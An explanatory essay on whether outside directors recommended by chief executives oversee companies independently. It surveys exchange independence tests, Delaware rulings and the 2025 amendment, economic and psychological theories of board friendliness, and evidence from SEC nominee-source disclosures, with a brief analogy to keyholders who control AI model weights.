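# Evidence on the independence of outside directors selected by chief executives

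## How outside directors are chosen and what counts as independent

Shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee a company. The board hires the chief executive, sets the chief executive's pay and can dismiss him or her. Chief executives have long had a say in who joins the board, so directors may owe their seats to the person they are meant to check. US law and stock exchange rules therefore require many directors to be independent, which mostly means free of financial and family ties to the company. Evidence is needed to determine whether directors who meet that standard but were picked by the chief executive oversee the company as well as those picked by someone else.

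The question also arises for artificial intelligence. A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever has them can run or alter the model. Some proposals would split control of the weights among keyholders, people whose consent is technically required before anyone can use, copy or change the weights. Under threshold custody, a set number of keyholders must agree, say any five out of nine. This stops a lone thief or rogue employee. Whether it also restrains the company's leadership depends on who the keyholders are, and the proposals don't specify who chooses them. If the leadership does, each keyholder is in much the same position as an outside director chosen by the chief executive.

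### The board and its members

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do. In practice, full-time executives run the company. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) describes the board's work as monitoring and advising top management. This section is concerned with monitoring, which means judging the chief executive's results, setting pay, restraining bad projects and replacing a chief executive who does poorly. Boards delegate much of this to committees, and the statute lets a committee have as few as one member, so very few directors can settle a large matter.

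In 2025 the board of the title insurer Fidelity National Financial included all three types of director. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) described the positions of its eleven members in *Ayers v. Foley*, a ruling of the Delaware Court of Chancery. Raymond Quirk, the executive vice chairman and a former chief executive, was an inside director because he held a management post. William Foley, who founded the company and used to run it, had chaired the board in a non-executive role since 2016. He was a gray director, meaning an outsider by title who has a business or family tie to the company or its managers. The board classed the other nine as independent, and even the shareholder who sued the board accepted that one of them, Halim Dhanidina, was independent of Foley.

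The difference between a gray director and an independent one can be small. Another of the nine, Cary Thompson, had a role at Bank of America, which did business with the company. The board counted him as independent, even though he abstained from a committee vote on a $50 million share grant to Foley partly because of that connection.

### How a director gets a seat

A nominating committee of board members proposes candidates, the full board puts them on a slate, and shareholders vote on the slate at the annual meeting. Coles and colleagues note that shareholders almost always elect the slate, except in the relatively few cases where dissident investors run their own candidates. Directors are therefore effectively chosen before the vote, when the slate is drawn up. Chief executives have taken part in that decision for as long as researchers have studied it, and at the very least they approve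 the slate. The investor Carl Icahn, quoted in the same paper, complained in 2005 that directors were "cronies appointed by the very CEOs they're supposed to be watching."

After the corporate scandals of the early 2000s, a committee of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) recommended new governance standards in June 2002, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the same year. The exchange revised its proposals to fit the Act and broadly match those of its rival Nasdaq, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, approved the result on November 4, 2003, according to the Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *NYSE Corporate Governance Requirements Finalized*. The exchanges introduced the requirement that most directors be independent and that independent directors control nominations, though people often credit the whole reform to Sarbanes-Oxley. The Act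 itself dealt with the independence of the audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts. In its filing with the SEC, the NYSE said it aimed to restore investor confidence by "empowering and ensuring the independence of directors".

The new rules took chief executives out of the formal nominating process but still let them suggest names. *Searching for Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2025) uses disclosures from a 2003 SEC rule that makes companies say who recommended each new independent director, and finds that chief executives still recommend many of them. A chief executive can also influence the choice indirectly, by asking someone else to assess a candidate, and that person may then make the recommendation. Search firms sometimes put forward people who already have ties to the chief executive.

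In 2011, Hewlett-Packard's nominating committee let the newly appointed chief executive, Léo Apotheker, sit on an ad hoc committee to find new directors. The ad hoc committee selected four candidates with professional ties to him. Investors and the firms that advise them on voting objected strongly, as Ferri and colleagues recount.

Old relationships among directors can influence board appointments years later, and no rule on the make-up of nominating committees covers the favors directors owe each other. Another Delaware ruling, *Dodiya v. Franklin* (Will, 2026), summarizes a shareholder's account of the sweetener maker Whole Earth Brands. According to the shareholder, the entrepreneur Martin Franklin put Irwin Simon on the board of a company Franklin led in 2002. Twenty years later, Simon recommended Franklin's son Michael for a seat at Whole Earth, and the board appointed him although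 he had never served on a public company's board. Within months, Michael Franklin became interim chief executive, again on Simon's recommendation.

### The exchanges' tests

The first part of the NYSE's two-part definition is a general judgment by the board. Under the NYSE's *303A.02 Independence Tests*, a director counts as independent only if the board finds that he or she has no material relationship with the company, either directly or through an organization that deals with it. According to Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*, such a relationship can be commercial, legal, charitable or familial, among other kinds.

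The second layer is a list of five conditions that disqualify a director from counting as independent, and boards may not waive them, according to FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final NYSE Corporate Governance Listing Standards*. They concern recent employment at the company, direct pay from it beyond director's fees, links to its auditor, executives who sit on the pay committees of each other's companies, and large payments between the company and the director's employer.

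The payment test on the checklist allows substantial business between the company and a director's firm. Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?* gives the NYSE limit as the greater of $1 million or 2% of the other firm's gross revenue, and Nasdaq's as the greater of $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue. If a director is an executive at a supplier with revenue of $200 million, the NYSE limit is $4 million a year and Nasdaq's is $10 million, so the supplier could receive $3 million a year from the company without breaching either. The board must still make its general judgment, and it can find that a director who passes every item on the checklist is not independent.

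The directors who apply the general test are judging their own colleagues, often people they recruited themselves. The checklist covers a director's ties to the company, but not whether the director is a friend of the chief executive or was chosen by the chief executive.

### Personal ties in the Delaware courts

Delaware judges take a broader view of independence because they have to decide whether a particular director can judge a particular matter fairly, given who stands to gain from it. The best-known example is In re Oracle, a 2003 Court of Chancery decision. Shareholders had accused Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, and other directors of insider trading. The board asked two new outside directors, both Stanford professors, to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. Neither had a financial stake in the decision. But one of the accused directors also taught at Stanford,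 another was a notable donor to the university, and Ellison had given it money and discussed giving more. The court held that the two professors had failed to prove their independence, reasoning that loyalty and social ties can bias judgment, as money can.

The burden of proof lay on the directors in that case, but it usually lies on the shareholder. The board decides whether to bring a company's legal claims, so a shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board must show that asking would be futile. The court assesses each director separately. A director is disqualified if he or she gained personally from the alleged wrong, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who gained or faces such liability. If at least half the board is disqualified, the suit may go ahead.

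In a later case about Ellison, *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation*, the Delaware Court of Chancery judge wrote that casual social relationships and minor business ties are not enough to compromise a director's independence, but he found the ties in that case substantial. The Delaware Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *Sandys Ex Rel. Zynga Inc. v. Pincus* rested partly on the exchange rules. Zynga's own board had declined to class two of its outside directors as independent under Nasdaq's standard. The court took that, together with their business relationships, as grounds for reasonable doubt about their impartiality, though meeting the exchange standard would not have settled the question in their favor.

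### Delaware's 2025 amendment

Senate Bill 21, which Delaware enacted on March 25, 2025, gave much more weight to passing the independence test. Many observers saw the bill as an effort to keep companies that were considering reincorporating elsewhere after unwelcome court decisions, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). The bill changed how courts treat a director's independence. It also created safe harbors, procedures that shield a conflicted transaction from legal challenge if the company follows them.

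Under the amended Delaware Code, if a listed company's board finds that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, the director is presumed to be disinterested in any transaction to which he or she is not a party. The presumption is "heightened", and a challenger can rebut it only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest or a material relationship with someone who has one. The relationship may be familial, financial, professional or of another kind, but it must be one that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. The fact that an interested person nominated or voted for a director is not "of itself" evidence that the director is not disinterested.

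When a chief executive has a personal stake in a deal, a director with no ties to the company is now strongly presumed to have no compromising tie to the chief executive either. But a close friend of the chief executive who has never done business with the company can meet every test of independence from it, and the shareholder must then find and plead the details of the friendship.

The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on February 27, 2026, in Rutledge v. Clearway (Paul Weiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*, 2026). The court considered whether the safe harbors unlawfully stripped the Court of Chancery of its powers, and whether the state could extinguish claims that had already arisen (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, 2026). It found no violation of the state constitution on either point. Neither question concerned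 the meaning of the new presumption.

In June 2026, in the Fidelity National case, Will held that the presumption applies beyond the safe harbors, including when a court decides whether a shareholder may sue without first asking the board. She read "substantial" as a matter of quality, so a large number of trivial facts is not enough. The shareholder needed to discredit six of the eleven directors. Foley was one, and the shareholder challenged five more. The judge found that he had not pleaded enough against three of those five, which ended his claim over the $50 million grant. The ties he cited included overlapping board seats, business relationships and minority co-investments in professional sports teams, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty* (2026). His challenge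 to the pay that directors had awarded themselves survived because the presumption does not cover a director who is a party to the transaction.

In the Whole Earth ruling of August 2026, Will held that the safe harbors were unavailable at that stage of the case. Michael Franklin, by then chief executive, had allegedly leaked confidential information to his father's firm, which went on to buy the company. The board found out, and later let him back into briefings that covered the sale. But Will let claims proceed only against Franklin and against Simon, who had negotiated a $1.4 million consulting contract for himself. She dismissed the claims against the other five directors because they had no such conflict and the shareholder had not shown that they acted in bad faith.

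### How researchers measure oversight

Legal tests classify directors by their ties. To learn whether this classification predicts how directors behave, researchers need outcomes they can count. Studies repeatedly use two such outcomes.

Turnover-performance sensitivity is how strongly poor company results raise the chance that the chief executive is dismissed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of board dismisses 2 in 100 chief executives after a good year and 8 in 100 after a bad one, a gap of six percentage points. If another kind dismisses 2 in 100 after a good year and 4 in 100 after a bad one, its gap is two points, and it responds a third as strongly. Researchers model how the chance of dismissal depends on performance and test whether that dependence weakens as the make-up of the board changes. Dismissals are hard to observe because companies often describe them as voluntary.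 Coles and colleagues use a rough rule that counts a departure as forced if the chief executive was under 60.

The announcement return is the change in a company's share price around a piece of news, minus the market's change over the same period. If the shares rise 1.0% on the day the company names a new director and the market rises 0.4%, the announcement return is 0.6%, or $60 million for a company worth $10 billion. It reflects investors' expectations of the director, which may be wrong.

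Both measures run into endogeneity, the problem that boards are not composed at random. If a chief executive delivers ten good years, most of the old directors will retire in that time, and nearly everyone on the board will have joined under her. If she then has a bad year and the board keeps her, the directors may have good reason to think the year was bad luck. In that case, her ability explains both the long tenure that filled the board and the decision to keep her. But a researcher who compares many companies will see that boards full of a chief executive's appointees rarely dismiss anyone, and may conclude that appointees are deferential.

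Comparing each company with itself over time removes differences that stay fixed, such as its industry, but not those that change, such as how much a board has learned about its chief executive. New rules do not always solve this problem. Ferri and colleagues point out that even if a regulator made every company use a search firm, the board would still choose the firm and set the search criteria. Natural experiments are therefore important, because in them something unrelated to the company's condition, such as a director's sudden death, changes who sits on the board.

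## Theories of why a chief executive's choice would weaken oversight, or would not

In the best-known economic theory of boards, a chief executive who has had a run of good years bargains for a friendlier board as part of the reward. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach set out this theory in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998). Other economists argue that a friendlier board can serve shareholders, because the chief executive will tell it more. Psychological and reputational accounts focus on what directors feel they owe the chief executive and which future board seats they hope for.

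### Bargaining over the board

The model has two periods. In the first, the directors see the company's results and revise their opinion of the chief executive's ability, which they can't observe directly. They may dismiss her and hire a replacement, or keep her and bargain over her salary and the make-up of the board. The board then decides whether to investigate her further, at a cost, and may dismiss her because of what it finds. Profits in the second period depend on the ability of whoever then holds the job.

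Independence here means a board's readiness to investigate the chief executive. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008) argue in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* that monitoring is a burden to directors, and probably a greater one for those with close ties to the chief executive. The chief executive wants directors who strongly dislike monitoring, because she values her job for more than its pay and an investigation can only raise her risk of losing it.

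In an invented example, candidates' ability varies around the average with a standard deviation of $40 million of profit a year, and luck adds yearly variation with the same standard deviation. For three years running, a chief executive beats the profit expected under an average chief executive by $40 million. Some of that is probably luck, so the directors' best estimate is that she is worth $30 million a year more than an average replacement. There is still about a 7% chance she is worse than average. An investigation that revealed her ability exactly would be worth only about $0.6 million a year to the company, because it would nearly always confirm that she should stay. The same investigation of a newcomer with no record would be worth about $16 million a year.

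Directors' distaste for monitoring also affects whom they investigate. Directors who count the trouble of an investigation as a $0.3 million cost would still investigate the successful chief executive. Friendlier directors, who count it as $2 million, would investigate a newcomer but not her. She therefore asks for friendlier directors, and the board has good reason to agree because it would lose far more if she left.

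If she had instead missed the normal profit by $40 million in each of the three years, the directors would expect a replacement to do $30 million a year better. She would have nothing to bargain with, and they would dismiss her. Hermalin and Weisbach assume that competition for the job keeps candidates from making demands, so the board keeps its independence when it hires her replacement.

A successful chief executive could take her whole reward in salary. Adams and colleagues explain why she takes much of it as a less independent board. The existing directors think their own degree of independence is about right, so a small reduction hardly matters to them, whereas a dollar of extra salary costs a full dollar.

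Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, drew three predictions from the model. Boards should become less independent over a chief executive's tenure, companies should become more likely to add independent directors after poor results, and chief executive turnover should depend more on company performance when boards are more independent. They judged the evidence for all three strong. Supporting the third prediction, Weisbach had found in 1988 that dismissals followed results more closely at companies where outside directors dominated the board.

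In this theory, directors whom the chief executive helped choose do monitor her less, but shareholders may still have made a reasonable bargain because she is hard to replace. Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried's explanation is that chief executives have too much power over nominations, and so can install a weaker board than shareholders would want, regardless of how well they have performed. Under either explanation, the board's independence would decline over a chief executive's tenure, so evidence of that decline can't be used to tell which is correct.

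### Ninety years of board records

Graham, Kim and Leary (2019) test these predictions over a much longer period in *CEO-Board Dynamics*. They assembled the names of officers and directors at US companies from 1918 to 2011, collecting much of the data by hand from old investment manuals. The draft covers more than 16,000 chief executives and about 87,700 company-years, enough to follow the same company under several leaders.

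The changes are mostly in the direction the bargaining theory predicts. Board independence rises when a new chief executive takes over and falls during her tenure, faster after good results. Chief executives' pay rises with tenure, and companies are less likely to replace powerful chief executives after poor performance.

The changes are very small, however. The share of independent directors falls by 0.14 percentage points per year of tenure. At that rate, a typical board of ten would take about 70 years to replace one independent director with a dependent one. The share rises by about half a percentage point at a change of leader, which is equivalent to one company in twenty replacing one dependent director with an independent one.

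Boards mostly stay about as independent as they were. About a third of the directors change when a new chief executive arrives, but the replacements are about as likely to be independent as those who left. Companies that began with relatively independent boards still tend to have them 30 years later. Hermalin and Weisbach predicted that independence would persist, but their model gives no figure for how much.

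Two findings fit the theory badly. When a company hires its chief executive from outside, board independence initially falls and then rises, but the theory predicts the reverse. Graham and colleagues suggest that an outsider needs advice from directors who know the company. They also studied chief executives who died suddenly in office. The stock return on the announcement was about 3 percentage points higher for powerful chief executives, meaning those who had served a long time, founded the company or also chaired the board, than for less powerful ones. If power came from rare talent, the return should have been lower for the powerful ones. The result fits better with Bebchuk and Fried's view that they had become too hard to remove.

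After the exchanges required majority-independent boards, the link within companies between a chief executive's tenure and board independence disappeared, and long tenure became a stronger predictor that the chief executive would also chair the board. Hermalin and Weisbach had argued that reforms would change little if they left the bargaining between chief executives and boards alone. On that view, one would expect chief executives to seek the chair in place of friendly directors. *CEO-board dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2020), the published version, also reports evidence of this substitution.

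The study uses a crude measure of independence because its records are so old. A director counts as independent if he or she has never been an officer of the company and does not share the chief executive's last name, so an old friend whom the chief executive recruited can count as independent. The tiny tenure effect therefore shows that chief executives rarely replace outsiders with insiders or relatives, but not whether they replace strict outsiders with lenient ones, which is the change that matters most for directors who are independent on paper.

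### What a strict board does not hear

Directors advise as well as monitor, and they depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about the company. Adams and Ferreira (2007) argue in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* that shareholders can therefore be better off with a friendly board.

In their model, the company must choose a project, and the chief executive decides whether to share information about it that the board may lack. The board then does its own research and decides how hard to try to take over the decision. If it succeeds, it picks the project it prefers; otherwise the chief executive picks, with the board's advice. Her preferences differ from those of shareholders (she may want a larger project, for example), and she also dislikes losing control, regardless of which project is chosen.

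Her choice comes down to a comparison. Let *V* be what better information is worth to her and *C* what it costs her if the board overrules her. Let *p*₁ be the chance that an informed board overrules her and *p*₀ the chance that an uninformed one does. Leaving aside that directors may slant their advice, she shares her information when

*V* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *C*.

An informed board knows better what to do, so it has more to gain from taking over, and *p*₁ is higher than *p*₀. Suppose *V* is 2 and *C* is 10. A friendly board might overrule the chief executive 5% of the time when uninformed and 15% when informed. Talking to it raises her expected loss by 1 (10% of 10) and gains her 2, so she talks. A strict board might overrule her 20% of the time when uninformed and 60% when informed. Talking would then raise her expected loss by 4, so she keeps quiet, and the board has to decide or advise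 without her information. In such a case, the best board for shareholders is the strictest one she will still talk to.

The result assumes that directors are more likely to overrule the chief executive when she tells them more. If they would overrule her equally often either way, *p*₁ and *p*₀ would be equal and she would always share information. The assumption also fails if one group advises and another monitors, as on the two-tier boards of several European countries. Adams and Ferreira conclude in their 2005 working paper that policies to increase independence can hurt shareholders under a single board but not under a two-tier one. Directors with their own sources of information would lose less when the chief executive withheld hers.

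In Adams and Ferreira's model, shareholders choose how friendly the board is, but they concede that shareholders may have little control over this. A chief executive who chose the board would have no obvious reason to pick the strictest one she could bear to talk to. Another model suggests the opposite could happen, so theory alone doesn't settle whether a chief executive's choice would weaken or strengthen oversight. In *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, both sides have private information about an investment, and powerful chief executives who nominate directors may want more monitoring than shareholders would choose.

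The kind of board shareholders prefer also depends on how much the chief executive already knows. *Biased Boards* models a board that can't commit in advance to how it will decide. If the chief executive's information is precise, shareholders prefer a slightly friendly board, because her communication with it is then worth protecting. If her information is poor, they prefer a slightly antagonistic board that will gather its own.

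A friendly board may also encourage effort. In a model by Andres Almazan and Javier Suarez, which Adams and colleagues simplify in their survey, a chief executive can do demanding work that improves the company's current strategy. Later, an opportunity may arise that needs a new leader. A strong board can use the threat of replacement to take away whatever she would gain from the work, so she has no reason to do it. A weak board can't make that threat if she has done the work, so she does it.

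*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) extends the argument about information to AI. A chief executive who can get private advice from an AI system needs the board's advice less and so tells the board less. In the model, companies respond by making boards less independent so that chief executives will share information again, and chief executives become harder to remove.

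Studies of acquisitions offer some support for the idea that friendly directors give useful advice. But the friendly-board theory and the bargaining theory both assume that directors close to the chief executive find monitoring harder, and neither includes a test of that assumption. Adams and Ferreira say openly that they adopt it because insiders know more. If monitoring were no harder for insiders, the best board would consist entirely of them, which is the opposite of what most advocates of governance reform recommend.

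### Debts, likeness and confrontation

Hermalin and Weisbach acknowledged in 2003 that formal models had not explained why directors are reluctant to challenge the chief executive. There are several psychological explanations, and who picked the director matters more in some than in others.

One theory is based on reciprocity. A board seat brings fees, standing and contacts, and people tend to feel that they should return favors. A director who owes the seat to the chief executive can do so by giving her the benefit of the doubt. The stock exchanges' independence tests don't detect this sense of obligation.

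Similarity can weaken oversight even when directors feel no debt to the chief executive. People often trust those who think as they do, and a chief executive is likely to suggest candidates who share her outlook. When results disappoint, such directors may sincerely agree with her that the strategy needs more time. But Adams and Ferreira show that directors also give less slanted advice when they want the same things as the chief executive, because they have less reason to steer her.

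Directors may also avoid confrontation, especially with someone who helped them. Joseph Bower, whom Adams and Ferreira quote from a 2002 article in *Corporate Board Member*, thought formally overruling a chief executive was "tantamount to firing the CEO". His example was Coca-Cola, where the board overruled Douglas Daft, who stayed on with much less power. If losing a vote weakens a chief executive that much, a director with moderate doubts has reason to keep them private.

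Uncertainty about colleagues' opinions can weaken oversight further. In a 1998 model by Vincent Warther, which Adams and colleagues summarize, each director forms a private opinion of the chief executive, and a director who reveals a bad opinion risks losing the seat if most of the others disagree. So all of them may stay silent even when most doubt the chief executive. Researchers can look for these feelings in surveys of directors, such as those by the management scholar James Westphal, but not in company records.

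A chief executive who wants loyal directors may have to accept less competent ones. Wagner (2007), in *Director independence as strategic behavior*, models loyalty as a board's agreement to a project that loses money but benefits the chief executive personally. Competent directors help her make better decisions, but she can get loyalty more easily from less competent ones.

### Reputation and future seats

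Many outside directors sit on several boards and hope to join others. In the early 1980s, Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued that this gives them a reason to become known as expert monitors. Hermalin and Weisbach replied that a reputation for not making trouble can be valuable too. Which reputation helps a director more depends on who chooses directors at other companies. If chief executives still control nominations at most companies, a tough director may get few offers, even if shareholders want tough directors.

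Concern for reputation can also make directors too aggressive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024), a plain-language account of the research on friendly and antagonistic boards, notes that some chief executives think their directors mainly want to protect their own reputations. It cites the OpenAI board's removal of its chief executive, which was quickly reversed, as an extreme example of an antagonistic relationship.

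In *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation*, von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2021) found that outside directors lost shareholder support after dismissing a chief executive, the opposite of what would be expected if shareholders rewarded toughness. They studied outside directors who sat on at least two boards, one of which had forced out its chief executive, and measured how shareholders voted on them at the other company, whose own condition had nothing to do with the dismissal. The share of votes withheld from or cast against these directors rose by 1.20 percentage points compared with other directors in the same industry and year. The increase was 19.6% of the average, which implies a rise from roughly 6% to 7%.

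Distraction does not seem to explain the rise in withheld votes. Replacing a chief executive takes directors' time away from their other boards, but so does a chief executive's sudden death, which brought no such rise. Poor results at the first company do not seem to be the cause either, because the rise remained when the researchers compared these directors with directors at similar companies that were equally likely to dismiss their chief executive but had not.

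The penalty followed particular kinds of dismissal: those made without a full succession in place, those prompted by poor performance, and those made during what are usually a chief executive's most productive years of tenure. It was larger for directors affiliated with the departing chief executive and for members of the committees responsible for hiring and monitoring her. Von Meyerinck and colleagues conclude that investors treat a dismissal as a sign that the board chose badly or acted late.

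Directors who helped choose a chief executive therefore have a reason to put off dismissing her, whether or not they feel loyal. In James Dow's 2013 model, directors keep a bad chief executive to avoid revealing that hiring her was a mistake. The penalty is too small to unseat many directors by itself, though, and the evidence on their careers is mixed. In the 2021 draft, directors involved in a dismissal held as many seats five years later as before, but at smaller companies. Board Agenda reported in January 2025 that, in a later version, these directors were more likely to leave the market for board seats altogether, and those who stayed typically lost seats within five years. An earlier study by Kathleen Farrell and David Whidbee, however, found that directors who remained at the company after a dismissal were more likely to gain seats elsewhere.

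### Predictions that separate the theories

Under all of these theories, directors may go easy on a chief executive. The theories differ on when directors do so and on what else researchers should expect to observe.

| Account | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Bargaining | Boards become friendlier because of good results. Two chief executives with equal tenure but different records should have different boards. |
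| Excess power over nominations | Boards weaken even under chief executives with ordinary records, and share prices rise when an entrenched one suddenly dies. |
| Friendly boards | Chief executives tell friendly directors more, so decisions that need advice improve. The benefit shrinks where directors have their own information or a separate body does the monitoring. |
| Reciprocity | Directors defer to the particular person who gave them the seat, even without an earlier friendship, and stop deferring when that person leaves. |
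| Similarity | Directors who resemble the chief executive agree with her even if someone else proposed them. |
| Fear of confrontation | Directors criticize the chief executive more in private than in open votes, and speak up once they know that colleagues agree. |
| Reputation | Directors' toughness depends on which other seats they want and who controls them, whoever gave them the present one. |

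## Records of who put the director forward

To test the reciprocity theory, researchers need to know who gave each director the seat, and companies seldom disclose that. For the 1990s, researchers could at least see whether the chief executive sat on the nominating committee. Since 2003, US companies have had to disclose who recommended each new independent director, but most never do.

### Chief executives on the nominating committee

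Until the exchanges changed their rules in 2003, a chief executive could openly help choose directors. In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, Shivdasani and Yermack (1999) used data from 1994 to 1996 to compare appointments at US companies with and without such involvement. They counted the chief executive as involved if she sat on the nominating committee, or if the company had no such committee, since nominations then fell to the full board, where she normally had a seat.

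Companies whose chief executive was involved in selecting directors appointed fewer independent directors and more gray ones. When they appointed an independent director, the announcement return was significantly lower than at other companies. The second result matters more here because every appointee compared was formally independent. In their working paper, Shivdasani and Yermack (1998) also reported that these independent appointees were more likely to sit on many other boards, a practice that activist investors dislike.

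The lower returns have more than one possible explanation. Investors may have expected a director whom the chief executive helped choose to be a weak monitor. But companies that let the chief executive sit on the nominating committee probably differ from the rest in other ways, and investors may expect any new director to achieve less there. Committee membership is also a rough measure of the chief executive's involvement. A chief executive on the committee may have accepted another member's candidate, and one who was not on it may have informally suggested a name to its chair. Such errors usually make the measured difference smaller than the real one.

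Shivdasani and Yermack noticed that companies were already removing chief executives from the selection of directors. Once the exchanges required independent directors to control nominations, researchers could no longer use nominating committee membership to identify which chief executives were involved in choosing directors.

### The 2003 disclosure rule

The SEC's rule covers the proxy statement, which a company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting. The company must state what kind of source recommended each new independent nominee: a shareholder, an outside director, the chief executive, another executive, a search firm or some other specified source. It must list every source that took part and anyone who caused the recommendation, such as a chief executive who asked an outsider to assess the candidate.

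The SEC first proposed that companies name the person who recommended a nominee. Commenters objected that this could have a "chilling effect" on searches, or make a nominee look unqualified because of who had made the recommendation. The final rule requires companies to disclose only the recommender's category, which still identifies the chief executive because each company has only one.

Ferri and colleagues searched proxy statements to find who had put forward 20,746 new independent directors who joined 4,327 companies between 2010 and 2019. They found a source for 5,590 (26.9%). Of the companies, 59.1% never disclosed a source, and of those that did at least once, only 24% disclosed one for every new director. To check whether their search had missed disclosures, they read every mention of 300 directors for whom it had found nothing. Only 11 had a disclosed source, in each case a large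 or activist shareholder.

Companies risk very little by ignoring the rule. The SEC only asks them to correct the filing, and Ferri and colleagues found about a dozen SEC letters on the subject in the whole period. Practitioners told the researchers that most institutional investors don't know the requirement exists. In a sample of 500 directors from 2004, the rule's first year, compliance was 40%, so it has fallen since. Enforcement can raise compliance. After the SEC introduced new rules on executive pay disclosure in 2006, it reviewed 350 companies' filings and wrote to those that fell short, and compliance rose sharply.

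An earlier study by Akyol and Cohen (2013) gives a very different impression of compliance. They assigned a source to all 5,219 new directors in their sample from 2004 to 2008. Ferri and colleagues think they relied on general policy statements, such as a sentence making the nominating committee responsible for recruitment. Nearly every company publishes such a sentence, and it often doesn't match the source the company gives for a particular director.

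Most failures to disclose who recommended a director look like neglect, since the companies that never disclose a source are mainly small ones with small legal departments. But at companies that disclose some sources and omit others, a new director with a direct link to the chief executive was 5.7 percentage points more likely than others at the same company to have no disclosed source, against an average of 56.7%. For directors over 70, the difference was 9.5 points. Both traits are more common among directors whom executives recommend, which suggests that companies sometimes hide the chief executive's role. Three other traits typical of such directors made no difference.

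### How often executives make the recommendation

Among the 5,590 directors with a disclosed source, search firms recommended 42.0%, independent directors 28.9%, the chief executive 14.7% and other executives 5.2%. Shareholders accounted for 9.8% and other sources for 7.8%, mostly under agreements with activist investors or as part of mergers and spin-offs. The figures add up to more than 100% because 421 directors had more than one source. The most common combination was the chief executive and independent directors, in 140 cases.

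Executives therefore recommended about a fifth of the directors whose source is known. Their share of all 20,746 directors is much less certain. It would be about 5% if they recommended none of the directors with no disclosed source and about 78% if they recommended all of them, but neither extreme is plausible. Ferri and colleagues argue that the true figure is higher than a fifth, perhaps substantially, because companies tend to omit the source when the chief executive was behind the choice. Smaller companies that disclose the source name an executive for about 22% of their new directors.

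Directors describe a larger role for management than the filings do. *CEO networks and the labor market for directors* (Kim, Fahlenbrach and Low, 2023) cites a 2016 survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 52% of directors said their boards used recommendations from management to find new directors, almost 90% said they used recommendations from fellow directors and 60% said they used search firms. The survey and the filings measure different things, since a board can consult management in every search and still appoint someone else's candidate most of the time.

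Search firms made 35% of the disclosed recommendations in 2010 and 45% by 2019, while the proportions made by chief executives and by independent directors fell. Search firms are more common at large companies, which can more easily afford them and face closer scrutiny.

### Whom executives recommend

Ferri and colleagues compared directors by source. They left out directors with more than one source and treated the chief executive and other executives as a single source. A direct link here means a recorded connection between the new director and someone already on the board.

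| | Search firm | Independent directors | Executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct link to anyone on the board | 26% | 42% | 30% |
| Of those with a direct link, linked to the chief executive | 70% | 49% | 84% |
| Direct link to the chief executive, as a share of all appointees (calculated from the two rows above) | 18% | 21% | 25% |
| First board seat | 31% | 45% | 49% |
| Former independent chair or lead director elsewhere, among those with board experience | 12% | 15% | 10% |
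| Women | 38% | 30% | 24% |

The contrast between 84% and 49% applies only to directors who already had a direct link to somebody on the board. Among all appointees, about 25% of executives' picks had a direct link to the chief executive, compared with about 21% of independent directors' picks. The gap was wider for links to the rest of the board. About 21% of independent directors' picks were linked to a board member but not to the chief executive, compared with only about 5% of executives' picks. A director recommended by an executive therefore seldom arrives with an ally on the board other than the chief executive.

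Ferri and colleagues had no data on personal ties, so these figures leave out friendships. A director who was the chief executive's neighbor or golf partner would appear in them as unconnected to the chief executive.

Ferri and colleagues found no sign that executives' picks were unusually accomplished. These directors had about as much executive experience as independent directors' picks, less experience on boards and fewer contacts. A chief executive may know accomplished people whom the other directors can't reach, which could be a good reason to accept her candidates. About a third of executives' picks were more than two steps away from anyone on the board, compared with a quarter of independent directors' picks. Executives' picks were more common where the chief executive was powerful. Of the companies that appointed them, 53% had a chief executive who also chaired the board, compared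 with 40% to 42% of the others. Ferri and colleagues conclude that chief executives use their influence to appoint loyal directors.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A thin résumé doesn't show that a director is loyal, and a chief executive may value good judgment or knowledge of the industry, which the study doesn't measure. The low share of women is also ambiguous. Ferri and colleagues suggest that chief executives may avoid women because other research has found boards with more women to be stricter monitors, but they concede that most chief executives are men who mainly know other men. Women made up 40% of the directors picked by female chief executives.

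Search firms' candidates were more experienced. A third of them had been chief executives of public companies, compared with just over a fifth of the directors from the other two sources. Boards seem to use search firms to find well-established executives they don't know personally. But search firms want repeat business, including the lucrative work of finding executives, so they have reason to please management. That may be why, when they did propose someone with a direct link to the board, the link was usually to the chief executive.

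### Recruitment through connections

Boards recruit heavily from people they know, whoever makes the recommendation. Cai, Nguyen and Walkling, in *Director Appointments*, studied 9,923 appointments between 2003 and 2014. They called a candidate directly connected if he or she had worked with a board member at the same company, and indirectly connected if the two had a former colleague in common. The average board had a direct connection to 0.4% of all directors in the database, but 29% of new directors came from that group. When indirect connections were included, the group grew to 13% of candidates and supplied 69% of appointees. Ferri and colleagues cite a figure of over 80% from the published version.

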